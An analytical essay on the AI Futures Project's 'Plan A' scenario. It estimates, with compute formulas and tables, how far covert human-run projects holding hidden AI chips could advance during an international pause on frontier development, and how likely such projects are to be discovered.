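The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. The plan accepts that superintelligence will come but would delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that the team had worried about covert projects from the start, because it assumed that the United States and China wouldn't trust each other at all. The team worked through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret site under a hydroelectric power station, and estimated how much power the site would need, how many smuggled chips it could get and how fast its AI would improve.

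The covert project in this branch of the scenario has about 500,000 H100e, or about 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. AI research and development uses about half of the world's total, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the compute used for research.

Converting that gap into a pace of research requires a rule for how much a shortage of compute slows the work. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up their own improvement.

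One reader calculated that the covert project would reach superintelligence around 2044, compared with 2031 in the branch where nobody slows down. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, so the reader asked why about a year's remaining work should take the covert project more than a decade. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little.

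That answer roughly fits its own rule. Suppose the leading company would have used 25 million H100e for research, fifty times the covert project's stock. If the rule holds across a gap that large, the covert project would be about 21 times slower (range 8 to 34). Work that would take the leading company a year would take the covert project about two decades on its own, or less if it could use published methods.

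The result also depends on which compute stock the model starts from. Readers of the supplement on covert projects reported a median of 1.5 million H100e, three times the number in the branch. By the same rule, tripling the compute would make the project a little more than twice as fast, cutting the time from 14 years to about six. That is still much longer than a two-year pause. But superintelligence is far harder to reach than a model one generation past Astra, so the long delay doesn't show that a short pause would be safe.

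### The authors' doubts and their critics

In its follow-up to *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could greatly improve the analysis. Most of the uncertainty in the compute rule comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The team also wants better bounds on what a covert project could gain by distilling lawful models, and better evidence on whether limiting large experiments would slow algorithmic progress.

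Theft of model weights is another open problem. In the scenario, the countries in the deal become confident in their defenses and resume building larger models in January 2030. If they weren't confident, they could stay paused longer, but the plan requires them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible.

One reader of the follow-up thought 1.5 million H100e was far too many to leave hidden. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second, which the reader believed was enough to run a human brain. The hidden stock could then run more than a million human-level minds, many of them faster than a person. The argument holds only if the brain estimate is right and somebody discovers an algorithm as efficient as a brain. The second condition is harder to meet in two years, but counting chips can't rule it out.

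The reply was that the 1.5 million figure does not yet allow for detection. The reader objected that the supplement's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of world compute already assumes that the United States has no unambiguous evidence of cheating. Both could be right, because the range covers chips acquired by the start of the deal, and a project that collects chips unnoticed can still be caught running them.

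Plan A doesn't rely on completely preventing a covert project from rediscovering algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. It slows algorithmic progress while letting lawful computing power grow, because covert projects can pick up the methods others develop but not their chips.

Tom Davidson criticized this choice for adding "dry tinder", meaning a growing stock of chips that could be used to start an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. He would rather hold back compute and let software improve. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a very reasonable alternative, but he worried that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. A 90 percent compute cut is closer to Davidson's proposal. It would give a covert project more published methods to use, and the chips switched off under the cut could also be used to start an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed, unless governments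 destroyed them.

### Why a halt makes hidden chips matter more

Plan A requires only that lawful projects stay ahead of a covert project, even if the covert project makes progress. Governments can adjust the speed of lawful development to maintain this lead, though Kokotajlo would still keep that development fairly slow, because the covert project would probably be stealing much of its progress from the lawful ones.

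He also uses relative size to answer people who fear small hidden clusters. If a secret group could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny amount of compute, the main laboratories could presumably do it within months, so anyone who believes this should be even more alarmed by existing data centers. If progress instead depends heavily on compute, governments can control it by controlling large data centers.

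This is a good argument for having some agreement instead of none. It is a much weaker argument for a halt, because a halt removes the faster lawful projects from the comparison. Kokotajlo, too, would worry more about a large covert project if nobody else were moving forward. He thinks leftover chips pose little threat within a couple of years but could do a great deal over decades. In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of the project said that 100,000 hidden GPUs wouldn't bring much strategic advantage under Plan A but might during a long shutdown.

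A less worried critic in that discussion thought espionage had a better than 70 percent chance of exposing such a project, and that countries serious enough to have destroyed their own chipmaking machines would then very likely bomb it. That is plausible for a shutdown with overwhelming political support, but a temporary cut of 90 percent might have less support.

The covert project's relative size depends on how much lawful compute remains. In the scenario, it has 500,000 hidden H100e, compared with about 100 million doing lawful research. A 90 percent cut today would leave 2 million H100e for all lawful work, so 500,000 hidden H100e would equal a quarter of the lawful total and 100,000 would equal 5 percent. After a 99 percent cut, 100,000 would equal half of it. If the rules forbade all frontier training, the covert project would have no lawful rival, and only the length of the pause would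 limit how far it got.

### Three hidden stocks

How far a project gets in that time depends on how many chips it has. A private group could probably hide 10,000 H100e at most, and a great power 100,000 to 300,000. In a third, unlikely case, one government has 660,000 H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China through 2025. The government would have to gather all of those chips or hide as many of its own.

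The calculation uses these inputs:

| Input | Value | Section that derives it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per H100e | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP a year | "How many chips does one frontier training run need?" |
| Share of compute left for the final run | 10%, or up to 25% when catching up | "How many chips does one frontier training run need?" |
| Efficiency growth per year | 1.5×, 2.1× or 3× | "How far do better algorithms shrink the hardware needed?" |
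| Compute a follower needs to match Astra | a tenth of OpenAI's | "Is catching up with a frozen frontier easier than passing it?" |
| Usable share of the hidden compute | 70% | "Could scattered or smuggled chips work as a training cluster?" |

The middle growth rate is simply near the geometric middle of the range for work beyond the frontier. Putting the inputs together gives the size of the final training run:

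final run = chips × FLOP per chip per year × usable share × years × final run's share × *a*^*s*

Here *a* is the yearly growth in efficiency and *s* is the number of years that pass before the final run starts. The last term converts the result into the compute the same model would have needed with the methods available on the first day of the pause.

A covert project with 100,000 H100e could do about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, of which 1.5 × 10^27 would be usable. The final run would start after 1.8 years and use a tenth of the usable compute, or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training methods become 2.1 times as efficient each year, they would be 3.8 times as efficient by then, so the run would be equivalent to 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods available at the start.

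| Hidden stock (H100e) | Duration | Raw compute (FLOP) | Final run at 1.5× | Final run at 2.1× | Final run at 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 year | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 2 years | 2.2 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
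| 660,000 | 1 year | 7.2 × 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^26 | 9.8 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 660,000 | 2 years | 1.4 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^27 |

These results assume that only a tenth of the compute goes to the final run. If a project can spend a quarter on it because it is copying what others have done, the run is about twice as large.

OpenAI used roughly 7 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train Astra. A follower that needs only a tenth as much compute has to reach roughly 7 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The target for one generation beyond Astra is 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

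With 10,000 chips, a project can't match Astra in a year, even if it uses a quarter of its compute for the final run. It could reach GPT-5's level, but anyone can already download a model that good. In two years it might match Astra if efficiency tripled each year, or if efficiency grew 2.1× a year and the project needed few experiments. Even this is slightly optimistic, because the tenfold saving includes about half a year of algorithmic progress.

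With 100,000 chips, a covert project could match Astra within a year at any of the three growth rates. This depends on the tenfold saving from being a follower. If Astra's methods were already so efficient that a follower saved nothing, the project would not match Astra within one year. To do so within two years, it would need either the fastest growth rate or relatively few experiments.

No project in the table gets a full generation past Astra in one year. The 660,000 chips produce at most about a quarter of the compute required. In two years, they reach the target if efficiency grows 3× a year, get about three quarters of the way at 2.1×, and fall well short at 1.5×. A stock of 300,000 chips, probably the most a great power could hide, would reach it only if efficiency tripled each year and the project needed few experiments, which is unlikely beyond the frontier.

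A smaller step forward is easier. At 3×, the 100,000 chips could within two years finish a run worth slightly more than Astra's. The resulting model might be a little better than Astra, or a little worse if the team made mistakes that OpenAI avoided.

The AI Futures Project's rule gives a rough check. At the end of 2025, the five best-supplied AI developers had just under 2 million H100e each on average. Kokotajlo guesses that frontier companies use maybe half of theirs for research and training, which would give a leader about a million for that work. After engineering losses, 660,000 hidden chips would perform like 462,000, so by the rule the covert project would be about 1.8 times slower than such a leader. In two years it would make about 13 months of normal frontier progress. With 100,000 chips it would make about three months' worth, and with 10,000 about two weeks'.

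The largest training runs have been growing around fivefold a year, so 13 months is about how long a leader would normally take to go from Astra to the 5 × 10^27 target. Both methods therefore put 660,000 chips near the borderline for a two-year pause. The check is only approximate, because the rule describes research that AI systems mostly do themselves. It also assumes the project starts level with the frontier.

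### Starting from existing weights

A project without its own weights can download an open model and train it further. Allowing for engineering losses, this takes about 600 to 2,900 H100e running for a year, so even the smallest stock considered here is more than enough. It is less clear whether the improved model would match Astra, because DeepSeek had stronger models to learn from when it made its gains this way. A group with 10,000 chips could try many rounds of further training, which seems a better use of them than pre-training a new model.

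Astra's own weights would be far more valuable. Another large round of reinforcement learning, including all the related experiments, would take 48,000 to 238,000 H100e in a one-year pause. The low end assumes that efficiency triples, and the high end assumes that it grows 1.5×. In a two-year pause, the range falls to 9,000–83,000 H100e.

| Hidden stock and duration | Match Astra from nothing | One generation past Astra from nothing | Somewhat past Astra from its weights |
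|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 for 1 year | no | no | no |
| 10,000 for 2 years | possible | no | only in the best case |
| 100,000 for 1 year | likely | no | possible |
| 100,000 for 2 years | likely | no | likely |
| 660,000 for 1 year | very likely | no | likely |
| 660,000 for 2 years | very likely | only with fast efficiency growth | very likely |

The last column applies to a government that already had access to the weights, a developer that defected, or a thief. For any of them, 100,000 chips could be enough to defeat a pause meant to stop all progress beyond the frontier, although "somewhat past" might mean only a few points on a benchmark.

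### Which assumption matters most?

With the middle growth rate and a tenth of its compute left for the final run, a project needs about 860,000 H100e to get one generation past Astra in two years. Changing one input at a time shows how fragile that number is:

| What changes | New value | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point and goal | somewhat past Astra, from its weights | 17,000–45,000 |
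| Duration | 1 year | 3.4 million |
| Duration | 3 years | 290,000 |
| Efficiency growth | 1.5× a year | 1.6 million |
| Efficiency growth | 3× a year | 450,000 |
| Usable compute | 50% | 1.2 million |
| Usable compute | 90% | 670,000 |
| Final run's share | 25% | 430,000 |

Having frontier weights at the start makes the largest difference, although a project that has them is also attempting something more modest. For a project that starts from nothing, the length of the pause matters most, because more time provides more chip-hours and better methods. Negotiators at least know how long they intend a pause to last.

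Efficiency growth matters almost as much, and nobody will know its rate in advance. Published estimates also span a wider range than 1.5× to 3× a year. The project would need about 52,000 chips if efficiency grew 10× a year, perhaps because AI assistants had become very good researchers, and 3.3 million if it did not grow. An effective restriction on research would therefore hinder the project more than a modest reduction in the hidden stock of chips, but it would be much harder to verify.

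The engineering losses matter less. Better links and spare parts could cut the requirement by about a fifth from the middle estimate, and very poor ones could raise it by two fifths. But utilisation of 15 percent instead of 35 would more than double the requirement, though the discount for unusable compute already covers some of that loss.

### Time to assemble a site

All of these figures assume that the chips start running on the first day of the pause. If a two-year project first had to spend six months collecting chips and preparing buildings, it would need about 1.1 million H100e instead of 860,000. It could use better methods by the time it started, which would make up for some of the delay. A one-year project with the same delay would lose half its computing time, and its requirement would nearly double to 6.5 million.

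Preparing before the pause avoids this. The AI Futures Project's estimate of what China could divert assumes a one-year head start, as long as the shorter pause. Many months of negotiation would give a government plenty of time to prepare. A company would be less likely to risk preparing before it knew whether the pause would happen.

### The chance of discovery

The larger projects are also much easier to find. With 10,000 H100e at each site and the same independent risk for every site, the chance that searchers find none of them is:

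| Hidden stock (H100e) | Sites | 1 year at 1% risk | 1 year at 5% risk | 2 years at 1% risk | 2 years at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 95% | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 90% | 60% | 82% | 36% |
| 660,000 | 66 | 52% | 3% | 27% | 0.1% |

The yearly risks are illustrative, but only one stock considered here could get a project a full generation past Astra from scratch, and that project would have to keep 66 sites secret for two years. The most dangerous project may be one with 100,000 chips and a copy of frontier weights, because it needs only ten sites and has a reasonable chance of staying hidden.

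*Plan A* expects detection to improve during its long slowdown. Its follow-up calls for faster work on lie detectors and on AI auditors that can inspect a project without revealing its secrets. A pause that began soon and lasted a year or two might end before either became reliable.

Losing one site wouldn't stop a large project. If each site had a 5 percent chance of being found each year, searchers would find about three of the 66 sites a year, and the project would lose little of its computing power. The greater danger is that other governments, once they know the project exists, might search harder, threaten an attack or restart their own frontier training. The timing of discovery would also matter, because a two-year project that leaves only a tenth of its compute for the final run wouldn't begin that run until about ten weeks before the end. If inspectors found the project and shut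 it down before then, it wouldn't have trained its new frontier model, even if it had run undetected for more than a year and a half.
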